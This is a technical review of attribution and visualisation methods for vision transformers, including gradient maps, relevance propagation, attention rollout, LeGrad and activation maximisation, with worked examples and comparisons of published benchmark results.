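Layer-CAM resembles Grad-CAM, but it weights the activation at each position by the gradient at that position instead of by the channel's average gradient. Both methods need a late layer. In ViT-B/32, changing a patch token after the last attention step cannot affect the class score, so the gradient of the score with respect to that token is exactly zero. Raatikainen and Rahtu therefore used the layer normalisation just before that step. This assumes that each token still describes its own patch. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) point out in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* that nothing in the architecture guarantees this.

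Guided backpropagation does worse on both transformers than on either convolutional network. Raatikainen and Rahtu describe Grad-CAM's 14.6 percent on Swin-T as worse than a random map. A random map must then score more than 14.6 percent, so the transformers' guided backpropagation maps are at most about two points above chance. Layer-CAM on ViT-B/32 has the best result in the table, so the low scores don't mean that the transformers fail to locate the objects. Layer-CAM's lead is larger for objects that cover less than a tenth of the image, where it puts 13.8 percent of its map on the object in ViT-B/32, against 3.8 percent for guided backpropagation.

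Raatikainen and Rahtu cite the PyTorch Grad-CAM package, which includes all the methods, as their source for consistent implementations. If its guided backpropagation also acts only on ReLU modules, the scores of 16.5 and 16.7 percent are for plain gradients, and the experiment compares guided backpropagation on one kind of network with plain gradients on another.

Their stability tests are compatible with this. In one, they cropped and enlarged part of a photograph, then compared the map for the enlarged crop with the same crop of the original map. The rank correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.47 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for VGG-16, but only 0.13 for ViT-B/32 and 0.11 for Swin-T. In the other, they compared the maps for consecutive frames of an artificial video with very little motion, and ViT-B/32 scored 0.74, higher than either convolutional network. A pattern tied to the patch grid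 could produce both results in ViT-B/32, because it would hardly change between frames but would no longer line up after the crop. Raatikainen and Rahtu suggest another cause for the drop under cropping, which is that late layers of a transformer draw on a more concentrated area of the image.

### Would a guided map still redraw the image?

According to Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation copies its input because it averages over many small, overlapping filters. A vision transformer has large patches that do not overlap. The following argument is inferred from their formula, not from experiments.

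Their estimate of about a thousand filters applies to patches of 27 values, and the number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of values. A patch in ViT-B/16 has 768 values, about 28 times as many. The same accuracy would therefore take about 28,000 neurons, but the first feed-forward layer has only 3,072.

That is four neurons for each value in the patch. The fully connected network that Nie and colleagues tested had nearly six per value and still did worse than a small convolutional network. Overlap partly explains this, because a convolutional network sums several noisy copies of each pixel, while a transformer's patch embedding gives only one.

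The patch embedding also has no nonlinearity. The first GELU comes after attention has mixed the patches and normalisation has rescaled them. At best, the averaging would recover a mixed token, which the backward pass would then have to turn into pixels. A randomly initialised vision transformer should therefore give a much poorer copy than a random VGG-16, with visible seams between the patches.

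A guided map that copies the image less faithfully would not be a better explanation, and large patches would not make the guided signal depend more on the class. One could test both predictions by replacing the GELUs with ReLUs in an untrained transformer and comparing guided maps for several classes.

### Why plain gradients are noisy in a transformer

If the guided rule doesn't transfer to vision transformers, the plain gradient is the natural fallback, but its maps look noisy and have a visible grid pattern. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) trace the noise to part of the derivative that they think an explanation should leave out.

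They write each layer as a linear operation whose weights depend on the input:

F(X) = L(X)·X + B

Here X contains the layer's input tokens, L(X) is the operation the layer applies to them, and B is a constant. Attention fits this form because, for given attention weights, the output is a weighted sum of the tokens multiplied by fixed matrices. In layer normalisation, the part of L(X) that depends on the input is the division by the standard deviation. A GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), which acts as a gate. A skip connection adds X itself.

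By the product rule, the derivative has two terms:

derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L)·X

Wróbel and colleagues call the first term the *effective transformation*, which describes what the layer did to this input. They call the second the *operator variation*, which describes how the weights the layer applies would have changed if the input had been slightly different. The second term is zero for an ordinary linear layer.

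In the small GELU network, the gates at the three hidden neurons are 0.841, 0.977 and 0.159, which gives an effective transformation of (1.00, −1.14) at the two pixels. Multiplying this by the pixel values and adding the results gives 1.00 − 2.27 = −1.27, exactly the network's output. The same calculation with the plain gradient gives −1.00, which doesn't match the output, although the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small change in the pixels.

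Operator variation adds noise because a tiny ripple in L can have a very steep slope. For example, if L(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x), L stays within one percent of 1, but its derivative swings between −10 and 10. Near x = 1, the effective transformation is about 1, while the operator variation can be ten times as large and can change sign when x moves by about 0.003. The plain gradient is the sum of the two, so it looks random.

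Wróbel and colleagues drop the second term by computing the attention weights, gates and scales as usual but treating them as constants on the backward pass. The result is no longer a derivative of the score, so it doesn't predict how changing a pixel would affect the score. It leaves out how a pixel affects where the network attends, which matters to anyone who wants to know why the network attended to a patch.

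### Grid patterns and averaging

The effective transformation still shows a grid, which Wróbel and colleagues attribute to the patch embedding and to the way attention routes information. The arithmetic of the patch embedding suggests how this happens. If E is the embedding matrix and h is the backward signal at a patch token, the signal at that patch's pixels is Eᵀh. Neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border get their values from different tokens, and no overlapping filter smooths the transition. E is also the same for every patch, so a pixel position with little weight in E is faint in all 196 patches. Attention adds differences between whole patches, because a patch that receives little attention in later layers gets a weak signal.

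Unlike the evidence for a class, the grid stays in place when the image moves. DAVE uses this difference to suppress it:

1. Flip the image at random, rotate it by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and add random noise.
2. Compute the effective transformation for the changed image.
3. Undo the flip, rotation and shift on the resulting map.
4. Repeat this 50 times, average the maps, and multiply the average by the original image, pixel by pixel.

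A tenth of the width is 22 pixels, more than one patch, so after step 3 the grid lines fall in different places and tend to average out. Wróbel and colleagues prove that the averaging preserves any part of the map that moves exactly with the image, and that it cannot make the map larger overall. This does not prove that the grid disappears.

The noise in step 1 is also stronger than calling DAVE a local average suggests. For standard transformers, Wróbel and colleagues mix the image x with Gaussian noise ε as (1 − t)x + √(1 − (1 − t)²)·ε, with t between 0 and 0.5. At t = 0.5, the image's contrast is halved and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. The map therefore partly reflects how the network processes heavily degraded versions of the photograph. Multiplying by the image in step 4 also adds some of the photograph's structure to the map, so a sharp outline in a DAVE map is weak evidence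 on its own.

### Dividing up the score

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. This method divides the class score layer by layer and aims to keep the total constant. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution to the output. A GELU has one input and one output, so all of the relevance passes through and there is no need to decide where to clip. The division in layer normalisation passes relevance through in the same way.

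Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the attention weights A and the values V. The ordinary rule would credit each of them with the full product and so double the total. AttnLRP gives half to each. For output O and its relevance R, the attention weight from token j to token i receives

Σₚ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

where p runs over the coordinates of the value vector and the small number ε prevents division by zero. For example, suppose that a token attends to two others with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and that their values are 5 and −5. The output is 4 − 1 = 3. If its relevance is also 3, the first weight and the first value get 2 each, and the second weight and the second value get −0.5 each, which still adds up to 3.

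The share that goes to the weights then has to pass through the softmax. If xᵢ is a score before the softmax, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ that weight's relevance, the score receives

xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

This step doesn't preserve the total relevance. A softmax produces equal weights even if all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the relevance to a constant term instead of to any token.

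These rules alone gave noisy maps for vision transformers, though not for language models. Achtibat and colleagues reduced the noise with the older γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as a neuron's output. At its extreme, the rule excludes opposing contributions, much as guided backpropagation discards negative signals. The strength γ needs tuning for each model and dataset.

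### How much the repairs help

Achtibat and colleagues tested their maps on ViT-B/16 with 3,200 ImageNet images. They removed parts of each image, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two class-score curves. A larger area means the map ranks the parts better.

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
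| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image, and here it does no better than chance. CP-LRP is an earlier version of relevance propagation that treats the attention weights as constants. A GELU maps z to zΦ(z), so passing the relevance through it unchanged is equivalent to multiplying the backward signal by Φ(z), which is the gate in DAVE. CP-LRP without the γ-rule is therefore nearly the same computation as DAVE before any averaging.

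We can therefore use the table to check the account by Wróbel and colleagues. Dropping the operator variation roughly triples the score, from 0.80 to 2.53, so that variation contributes much of the noise. But the γ-rule brings a larger gain, so much noise must remain in the effective transformation. Passing relevance through the softmax adds only 0.13, which suggests that DAVE loses little in this kind of test by holding the attention weights constant. This may not extend beyond image classifiers, because the same step raised the score from 7.85 to 10.93 in a language model predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles.

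Wróbel and colleagues tested whether a map depends on the class. They built 500 two-by-two grids, each with ImageNet photographs from four different classes. They then computed the map for one class at a time and measured how much of its positive part fell in that class's quarter. A map that ignored the class and spread evenly over the grid would score 25 percent. In the table below, DeiT-B and DeiT-III-B have nearly the same design as ViT-B/16 but were trained differently. DINO learned without labels, and Wróbel and colleagues trained a classifier on top of it.

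| Positive part in the correct quarter (%) | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

Plain gradients score only five to eight points above chance, and averaging them over noisy images changes little. Together with the results of Achtibat and colleagues, this is good evidence that a raw gradient map reveals very little about why a vision transformer chose a class, even though the gradient is computed correctly.

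DAVE's lead over AttnLRP is harder to judge, because Wróbel and colleagues generally ran rival methods with default settings and AttnLRP depends on tuning γ for each model. The lead is under two points on ViT-B/16 and much larger elsewhere. On a second measure, the share of the map inside a box around the object, DAVE scored 78.6 percent on ViT-B/16, while a method that combines relevance with attention maps scored slightly higher, at 80.8 percent. Neither comparison includes guided backpropagation.

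Wróbel and colleagues also applied DAVE to B-cos transformers, which are designed so that their weights can serve as an explanation. The built-in explanation put 79.7 percent of its attribution in the correct quarter for a model with an ordinary patch embedding and 87.7 percent for one that starts with convolutional layers. DAVE raised these figures to 84.0 and 88.4 percent. The smaller gain for the second model is consistent with the idea that the patch embedding causes part of the problem, though two models are weak evidence.

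Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the backward pass in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. They cover different regions of an image and search for the small set that best preserves the class score. They report much better results than plain gradients on a large vision transformer. However, their search maximises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, and a thorough search can take about 4,000 runs of the network per image.

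### Maps for a single neuron

All of these benchmarks concern class scores. To map one neuron, the backward pass has to start from that neuron's value, and a feed-forward neuron in ViT-B/16 has 197 values per image, one per token. Starting from the value at one patch token gives a map for that position. The map tends to include the patch itself, because the skip connections lead back to it, and can include any other patch whose information reached the token through attention. Starting from the sum over all tokens mixes these maps.

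Captum's neuron-level version of guided backpropagation uses the same code as its class-level version, so it too returns the plain gradient for a GELU network. DAVE and AttnLRP are better candidates because DAVE needs only a single number to start from, such as a neuron's value, and Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP with neurons in mind.

They demonstrated this on a language model, Phi-1.5. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 3948 in layer 17 and used AttnLRP to find which words were responsible, which turned out to be words about cold. They then switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, in layer 18, that they had linked to sweets. Before the change, the model continued "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic"; afterwards, it continued with a candy store. Intervening on the neurons tests the interpretation of them, which a saliency map alone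 cannot do, though changing both at once doesn't show how much the cold neuron contributed by itself.

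## Attention maps: read directly, combined across layers, and weighted by gradients

A vision transformer computes attention weights for every image it classifies, so mapping them requires no backward pass. An ordinary convolutional network has nothing equivalent, so the issue is whether attention maps show what people think they show, rather than whether an older method still works on a transformer.

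### What a single map shows and omits

An attention map is one row of one head's attention matrix, laid out over the image. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads and 197 tokens, so each image produces 28,368 rows. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual choice, which it calls raw attention. This method takes the class token's row from each head in the last block, averages these rows, and discards the weight that the class token gives to itself. In ViT-B/16 this leaves 196 weights, which form a 14 by 14 grid.

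DINO made these maps popular. In 2021, Caron and colleagues displayed the class token's attention in DINO's last block, one head at a time, and the bright areas followed the outlines of objects. DINO had been trained without outlines or class names, so the maps are good evidence that the network holds information about where objects are. They can't explain a classification, because DINO in its original form doesn't classify images.

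In a classifier, the attention map leaves out most of the computation between the patches and the score. The head multiplies each patch's attention weight by the patch's value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much the patch contributes. Suppose a head gives one patch a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The first patch then adds a vector of length 0.06 and the second adds a vector of length 0.8, but the map shows the first patch as more important.

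Averaging over heads also hides how much each head contributes, because the matrix that combines the heads can amplify one and nearly cancel another. The map leaves out the feed-forward steps, the skip connections and all earlier blocks. Attention weights are never negative and don't depend on which class we ask about, so the map can't show evidence against a class, or differ between "dog" and "cat" in a photograph of both.

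The same problem affects neurons. All 3,072 feed-forward neurons at one token in one block take input from the same attention step, so raw attention gives them all the same map.

Attention weights are more useful for describing how a head behaves. Keras' *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* computes a head's mean attention distance by multiplying the distance from a token to each other token by the attention weight and adding up the results. For example, a head that gives a weight of 0.5 to the patch itself, 0.3 to a patch 16 pixels away and 0.2 to one 160 pixels away has a mean distance of 0 + 4.8 + 32 = 36.8 pixels. This distance does not show why the network chose a class.

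### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 because tokens mix from block to block, so attention to a late patch token isn't necessarily attention to its patch. Rollout follows the weights back to the input. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, write it as

Âₗ = ½Āₗ + ½I

R = Â₁₂ · Â₁₁ · … · Â₁

where Āₗ is the attention matrix of block l averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix I represents the skip connection. The map is the class token's row of R. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, leave out the two halves, which multiplies R by 2¹² = 4,096 and makes no difference once we rescale the map.

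Consider a transformer with two blocks, a class token and two patches. In the first block, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while the class token and patch 2 attend only to themselves. In the second block, the class token attends only to patch 1, so raw attention gives patch 1 all the weight. But rollout treats patch 1's token after the first block as half patch 1 and half patch 2. The class token then takes half of its content from that token, so its row of R is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the two patches get equal weight.

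This is an improvement only if the skip connection and the attention step always contribute equally, as rollout assumes. If attention adds only a small vector to a large one, the skip connection contributes far more than half. Rollout also assumes that all heads matter equally and that tokens combine in proportion to their attention weights. It still omits the values and the feed-forward steps, and it produces the same map for every class.

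Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes the maximum flow. It takes much more computation, and Bousselham and colleagues note that it has had little testing on images.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two methods in 2021 that make the map depend on the class. The first combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation. The second is simpler and replaces the averaged attention matrix in rollout. For each head, it multiplies every attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, and it sets negative results to zero. In the notation of Cui and colleagues,

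Āₗ = I + average over heads of (∇Aₗ)⁺ ⊙ Aₗ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ keeps only positive ones.

The gradient restores much of what raw attention omits. A head's output for token i is oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j. If gᵢ is the derivative of the class score S with respect to oᵢ, then

∂S/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ

The right-hand side contains the value vector and gᵢ, which depends on the matrix that combines the heads, on every later layer, and on the chosen class. Multiplying the derivative by Aᵢⱼ gives a first-order estimate of what token j contributes to the score through that head. The derivative treats each attention weight as free to change alone, although raising one would make the softmax lower the others.

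Here is one row of a class token's attention to three patches:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| Product after clipping | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |

The class token attends most to patch 2, but patch 2 lowers the score, so clipping removes it from the map and patch 3 receives 90 percent of the total. In the clipped row, patch 2 looks the same as a patch with no effect. The three products add up to zero before clipping, so by this estimate the head has no net effect on the class score, but they add up to 0.20 afterwards.

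Clipping before averaging over heads can also reverse a patch's sign. If one head gives a patch −0.20 and another gives it +0.05, the average is −0.075, but the method first clips −0.20 to zero, which makes the average +0.025.

Guided backpropagation clips for a similar reason, but it does so during the backward pass, so every layer below receives an altered signal. Chefer and colleagues leave the backward pass unchanged and clip the attention matrices afterwards. Their gradients are therefore correct derivatives, and the method works in a network with GELUs. However, multiplying the clipped matrices across 12 blocks produces values that rank the patches but don't predict how much the score would change.

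### Keeping the negative contributions

Cui and colleagues asked why this clipping became standard. They found little justification in the papers by Chefer and colleagues beyond a preference for positive evidence, so they tried two alternatives on ViT-Base.

Using the absolute value of the gradient highlighted the objects in a photograph but didn't distinguish their classes. Keeping the signs worked well on photographs containing two classes, where the region of the other class turned negative. On photographs of a single object, it marked only part of the object. The proposed explanation is that all 1,000 class scores draw on the same region in these photographs, so there is no competing region where the negative values can fall.

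They got around this by adding a second class, either by placing a photograph of a zebra beside the image or by starting the backward pass from a comparison of two class scores. In one case, ImageNet labelled a photograph "kite" and the network predicted "bald eagle". Their map showed the white head as evidence for "kite", although a white head is the bald eagle's best-known feature. When they looked through the training photographs for "kite", they found many bald eagles. A map of positive evidence for one class would have been much less likely to lead them to this discovery, though this is a single example.

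They also compared signed and clipped maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each joined to an image of a zebra. The two did about equally well when the highest-ranked tokens were removed first, but signed maps did clearly better when the lowest-ranked tokens were removed first. The test favours signed maps, because they rank the zebra last and removing a competing animal raises the score of the correct class.

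Negative entries also cause a problem when we multiply the matrices. A path with two negative entries gets a positive product, as if two pieces of evidence against a class were evidence for it. Clipping avoids this, which may be a better reason to clip than the ones Cui and colleagues found.

### LeGrad

LeGrad, by Bousselham and colleagues, drops the attention weights and keeps only the positive gradients, which for the row above would give (0.1, 0, 0.6). It measures how much the score would rise if a token attended more to a patch, whether or not the token attends to it now.

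LeGrad also adds the blocks' maps together instead of multiplying them. For each block, it averages the output tokens, computes a class score from that average, and takes the gradient of this score with respect to the block's attention weights. It then averages the positive gradients over heads and query tokens to get the block's map. The final map is the average of these maps, so a near-zero value in one block can't erase a patch the way it could in a product.

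Bousselham and colleagues found that clipping, which discards negative gradients, slightly improved LeGrad. They removed image regions from least to most relevant and measured the area under the network's accuracy curve, where higher is better. Clipping raised the area from 52.0 to 54.5 percent in a large transformer, ViT-L/14, and from 60.3 to 61.7 percent in a larger one, ViT-H/14. When they removed the most relevant regions first, where lower is better, the area fell from 16.8 to 15.2 percent for ViT-L/14 and stayed at 18.3 percent for ViT-H/14.

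### When rollout beats raw attention

The table below compares the methods on the same test, using two ViT-B/16 models. One was trained with the OpenCLIP software to match images with captions, and the other was trained to classify ImageNet images. The test uses the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and each map is computed for the correct class.

| Area under the accuracy curve (%) | OpenCLIP, least relevant first (higher is better) | OpenCLIP, most relevant first (lower is better) | ImageNet, least relevant first (higher is better) | ImageNet, most relevant first (lower is better) |
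|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 47.0 | 20.2 | 45.6 | 24.0 |
| Rollout | 44.4 | 23.0 | 53.1 | 20.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 45.3 | 22.9 | 43.0 | 27.0 |
| Chefer's second method | 49.3 | 17.7 | 55.7 | 16.8 |
| LeGrad | 52.3 | 14.0 | 56.4 | 14.1 |

Raw attention does better than rollout on the OpenCLIP network and worse on the ImageNet network, although the two architectures are nearly the same. Whether combining layers helps therefore depends on how the network was trained. Chefer's method and LeGrad do better than both on either network, which supports the use of gradients. The LeGrad result comes from its own developers, and LeGrad isn't always the best method in their tests. TextSpan, which compares a network's internal features with a text description, scored slightly higher (52.8 percent) on this OpenCLIP network when the least relevant regions were removed first.

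Model size also affects the results. In ViT-bigG/14, an OpenCLIP model with about 2 billion parameters, rollout scored 38.4 percent with the least relevant regions removed first and 48.7 percent with the most relevant removed first. Removing the regions rollout marked as important did less damage than removing those it marked as unimportant, so its ranking was worse than random. Raw attention scored 56.6 and 31.3 percent on the same network. One known problem is that a few background tokens attract a great deal of attention.

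The ranking changes again when the methods are judged by how well they locate objects instead of by faithfulness. OpenImages V7 contains photographs in which people marked points as on or off a named object. Bousselham and colleagues kept the parts of each map above half its maximum value and measured their overlap with those points. On the OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, LeGrad scored 48.4 percent, compared with 8.8 for rollout, 5.9 for Chefer's method and 0.9 for raw attention.

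Raw attention therefore scores far below rollout on location, even though it ranks patches better in the same network. The cut-off probably explains part of this gap. If one patch is extremely bright, almost all the others fall below half of the maximum, however sensibly the map ranks them. The cut-off may also explain some of LeGrad's fivefold lead over the next method, because that lead is much smaller in the removal test.

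### An audit on wafer maps

Jia and colleagues compared three kinds of map on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. They trained it to recognise nine defect patterns in wafer maps, which are 64 by 64 pixel diagrams of the failed chips on a silicon wafer. The model divides each diagram into patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

Their main measure is deletion. They set pixels to zero, from most to least relevant according to the map, and computed the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A low area means the pixels the map ranks highest are ones the prediction depends on.

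| Map of ViT-Tiny | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.211 |
| Class token's attention in the last block | 0.367 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |
| Random order | 0.480 |

The first two figures are averages over three separately trained copies of the network. The other two come from one copy, on which rollout scored 0.221. Here the combined map clearly beats the map from the last block alone, as it did for the ImageNet classifier above.

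The Grad-CAM figure deserves less weight. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last transformer layer, and the example they show is blank. As the previous section explained, the gradient at that layer's output is exactly zero for every patch token. A blank map has no ranking, so we would expect it to score at chance. Bousselham and colleagues used the eighth layer of ViT-B/16 because Grad-CAM worked best there. The audit therefore doesn't show that Grad-CAM fails on vision transformers. It is also weak evidence for Jia and colleagues' view that rollout did better on ViT-Tiny partly because it reads the attention weights directly.

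They also applied RISE, which doesn't use the network's internals. It covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked image. Its deletion area on the same transformer was 0.093, so even rollout missed many of the pixels that mattered. Jia and colleagues accept that reading the attention weights doesn't guarantee the best map.

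The advantage of ViT-Tiny with rollout over other pairs of network and map depended on how Jia and colleagues removed the pixels. When they set pixels to zero, it had the lowest area of the four networks in the audit, at 0.221. When they blurred the pixels instead, its area rose to 0.693, and a convolutional ResNet with Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.559. Zero means background on a wafer map, so setting pixels to zero deletes a defect, while blurring a cluster of failed chips may leave a recognisable smudge. Comparing areas across networks is risky in any case, because some networks' confidence falls more slowly as pixels are removed.

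The audit's second dataset, MVTec AD, has photographs of manufactured items with the defects outlined. Among the four networks' main methods, rollout had the worst deletion area (0.770) but the best overlap with the outlined defects (0.244, against at most 0.141 for the others). Jia and colleagues conclude that attention covered the defects without ranking the pixels that the decision used. Another possible explanation is that a patch of zeros looks like a defect to the network. The network would then keep classifying the image as defective whichever pixels were removed, and the deletion test would reveal little.

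### Faithfulness and human gaze

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, compared attention maps with one another and with where people look. They also proposed RFEM, a version of rollout that multiplies the attention matrices separately for each head, keeps only values well above that head's average, and then combines the heads. A variant, RFEM-Class, first weights the attention by its gradient without clipping the negative values.

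They used photographs of Mexican buildings with recordings of people's gaze, and photographs from SALICON, where mouse movements stand in for gaze. Insertion, the reverse of deletion, adds pixels to an empty image in order of relevance, so a high area under the curve is good.

| Map | Buildings: deletion (lower is better) | Buildings: insertion (higher is better) | Buildings: correlation with gaze | SALICON: correlation with gaze |
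|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.848 | 0.410 | 0.550 |
| Chefer's first method | 0.325 | 0.867 | 0.447 | 0.630 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.552 | 0.417 | 0.673 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.820 | 0.388 | 0.630 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.282 | 0.878 | 0.489 | 0.676 |

On the same network and photographs, AttnLRP, the relevance method from the previous section, does better than Chefer's method on the deletion test but much worse on the insertion test. It matches gaze less closely than Chefer's method on the images of buildings, but more closely on SALICON. All the methods score between 0.312 and 0.325 on the deletion test for SALICON, so the test hardly separates them there.

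Comparing a map with human gaze tests whether the map marks what people look at, not whether it is faithful to the network. If the network relied on something in the background, a faithful map would look implausible to people. Ayyar and colleagues accept this distinction and argue that a useful map should be both faithful and plausible.

Their stability test shows that gradient-weighted maps are less stable than rollout maps. They changed the photographs slightly and measured how much each map changed in proportion. For the buildings, the figure was 2.3 for rollout and 13.5 for Chefer's method, and on SALICON it was 1.5 and 10.3. Rollout's stability doesn't prove that its maps are better, since a map that never changed would score best. But two nearly identical photographs can evidently get quite different gradient-weighted maps, which is a reason not to read much into the details of any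 single map.

### Images that raise a query-key score

An attention map shows where a head attended in a particular photograph. To find out what a head looks for in general, researchers have adapted activation maximisation to attention. They choose a head, a query patch i and a key patch j, and change the image by gradient steps to increase

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √64

which is the score before the softmax. The score is a better target than the attention weight, because the optimiser could raise the weight simply by lowering the scores of all the other patches.

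In the informal slides *Further Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Models*, Ottlik tried this on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The images for heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 looked strange, and Ottlik found it hard to tell which parts belonged to the query and which to the key.

The difficulty arises partly because an attention score compares two vectors computed from the image, the query and the key, whereas a convolutional neuron compares the image with fixed weights. Many pairs of patterns can therefore give the same score. For example, if bias terms are ignored, reversing the signs of both vectors leaves the score unchanged, so two opposite pairs of patterns can be equally good answers. In later layers, each token also contains information from other patches, so the optimiser can put part of the query's pattern almost anywhere in the image.

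Patterns were more consistent when Ottlik used the same patch as query and key. For one head in layer 2, patches 10, 20 and 30 gave similar patterns, and patterns were also similar across patches for a second head in that layer. Optimising all patches at once sometimes reproduced the pattern, as for one head in layer 1, but failed for another head in the same layer.

These clearer pictures show only what makes a patch attend to itself. Suppose a head's queries respond to eyes and its keys to noses, so that eye patches collect information from nose patches. Optimising two separate patches would ideally produce an eye in one and a nose in the other, but optimising a single patch would force both into 16 by 16 pixels and show neither clearly.

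A high score doesn't guarantee that the head attends mainly to the chosen patch either. Ottlik noticed that in the early layers the class token receives a large weight by default, and some heads attend to almost nothing else. Even after an image was optimised for a different patch, that patch often scored lower than the class token or a nearby patch.

Marx, Kim and colleagues (2024) also optimised images for attention scores in *Explainability Perspectives on a Vision Transformer*, an IEEE VIS workshop contribution. They report that attention heads, like neurons, focus on more complex patterns in deeper layers, and they warn against relying on any one method. A pattern can become more complex without showing which half belongs to the query, so this finding doesn't contradict Ottlik. *How Vision Transformers See* reports that optimising images for individual neurons in the attention layers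 of ViT-B/16 produced pictures that looked like noise.

Ottlik suggests fixing the query patch and optimising only the key patch. This would remove one source of ambiguity, at least in early layers, where a token still consists mostly of its own patch. Pasting the resulting pattern into ordinary photographs would also test whether the head's attention weight, and not just its score, rises at that patch.

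## Synthetic images that excite a transformer's neurons

A feed-forward neuron is an easier target for activation maximisation than an attention score because its weights are fixed, so the optimiser has only the token's vector to adjust. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) optimised images for these neurons, mostly in ViT-B/16, and obtained pictures that people can interpret.

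### The objective

They choose a neuron and start from random noise. If fₚ(x) is the neuron's value at patch p for the image x, the optimiser looks for

x* = argmax Σₖ [ Σₚ fₚ(aₖ(x)) − λ·TV(aₖ(x)) ]

Each aₖ is a random alteration of the image. TV is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is higher for a noisy image than for a smooth one. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty.

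The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign in front of λ. Because the expression is maximised, a plus sign would reward noise. Ghiasi and colleagues write that they penalise total variation, so they almost certainly meant the minus sign used above. The slip may come from optimisation code, which usually minimises a loss and therefore adds the penalty.

Each alteration has three steps:

1. Shift the image by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically.
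2. Multiply the colours by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.72, and add a random number between −1 and 1 to each colour channel.
3. Add random noise to every pixel.

The standard deviation of the noise falls steadily from 0.5 to zero during the run. Strong noise early on disrupts patterns that excite the neuron only if every pixel is exactly right. The shift is especially useful in a transformer. In ViT-B/16, 32 pixels is the width of two patches, so a pattern has to excite the neuron wherever the patch borders fall.

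The Adam optimiser runs for 400 steps and uses eight altered copies of the image at each step. The step size starts at 0.1 and falls to zero, and λ is 0.00005. Each image takes at most 90 seconds to generate.

Summing over the patches tends to make the optimiser cover the whole image with a texture that moderately excites the neuron, even if the neuron responds far more strongly to one well-formed object. A single patch with an activation of 5 adds 5 to the sum, while 196 patches with an activation of 1 add 196. The same repetition appears when researchers optimise a whole convolutional channel, so a repetitive picture is weak evidence that the neuron detects something repetitive.

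The GELU's negative slope also changes the procedure. At a patch where the neuron's input is −2, a gradient step that raises the output pushes the input further down, towards an output of zero. With a ReLU, such a patch would have no influence. The effect should be small, because the slope at −2 is only −0.09, while any patch with a clearly positive input has a slope near 1.

### Why queries, keys and values gave noise

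The same procedure failed on queries, keys and values, where Ghiasi and colleagues got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. Images for the vectors that enter the attention step were roughly meaningful in early layers but not in deeper ones.

Their explanation is that features are crowded together, which amounts to superposition. Outside the feed-forward layer, a token has only 768 values to hold all its features, so an image that maximises one value mixes several features. The feed-forward layer is wider and has room to keep features separate.

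Another explanation is that queries, keys and values, like the vectors along the skip connections, have no preferred axes. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, and the matrix that combines the heads can undo any rotation of the values. Training therefore doesn't favour aligning a feature with one of the head's 64 coordinates. If this explanation is right, each of the 768 coordinates would be an arbitrary mixture of features, and would give a poor picture even if the network had few features.

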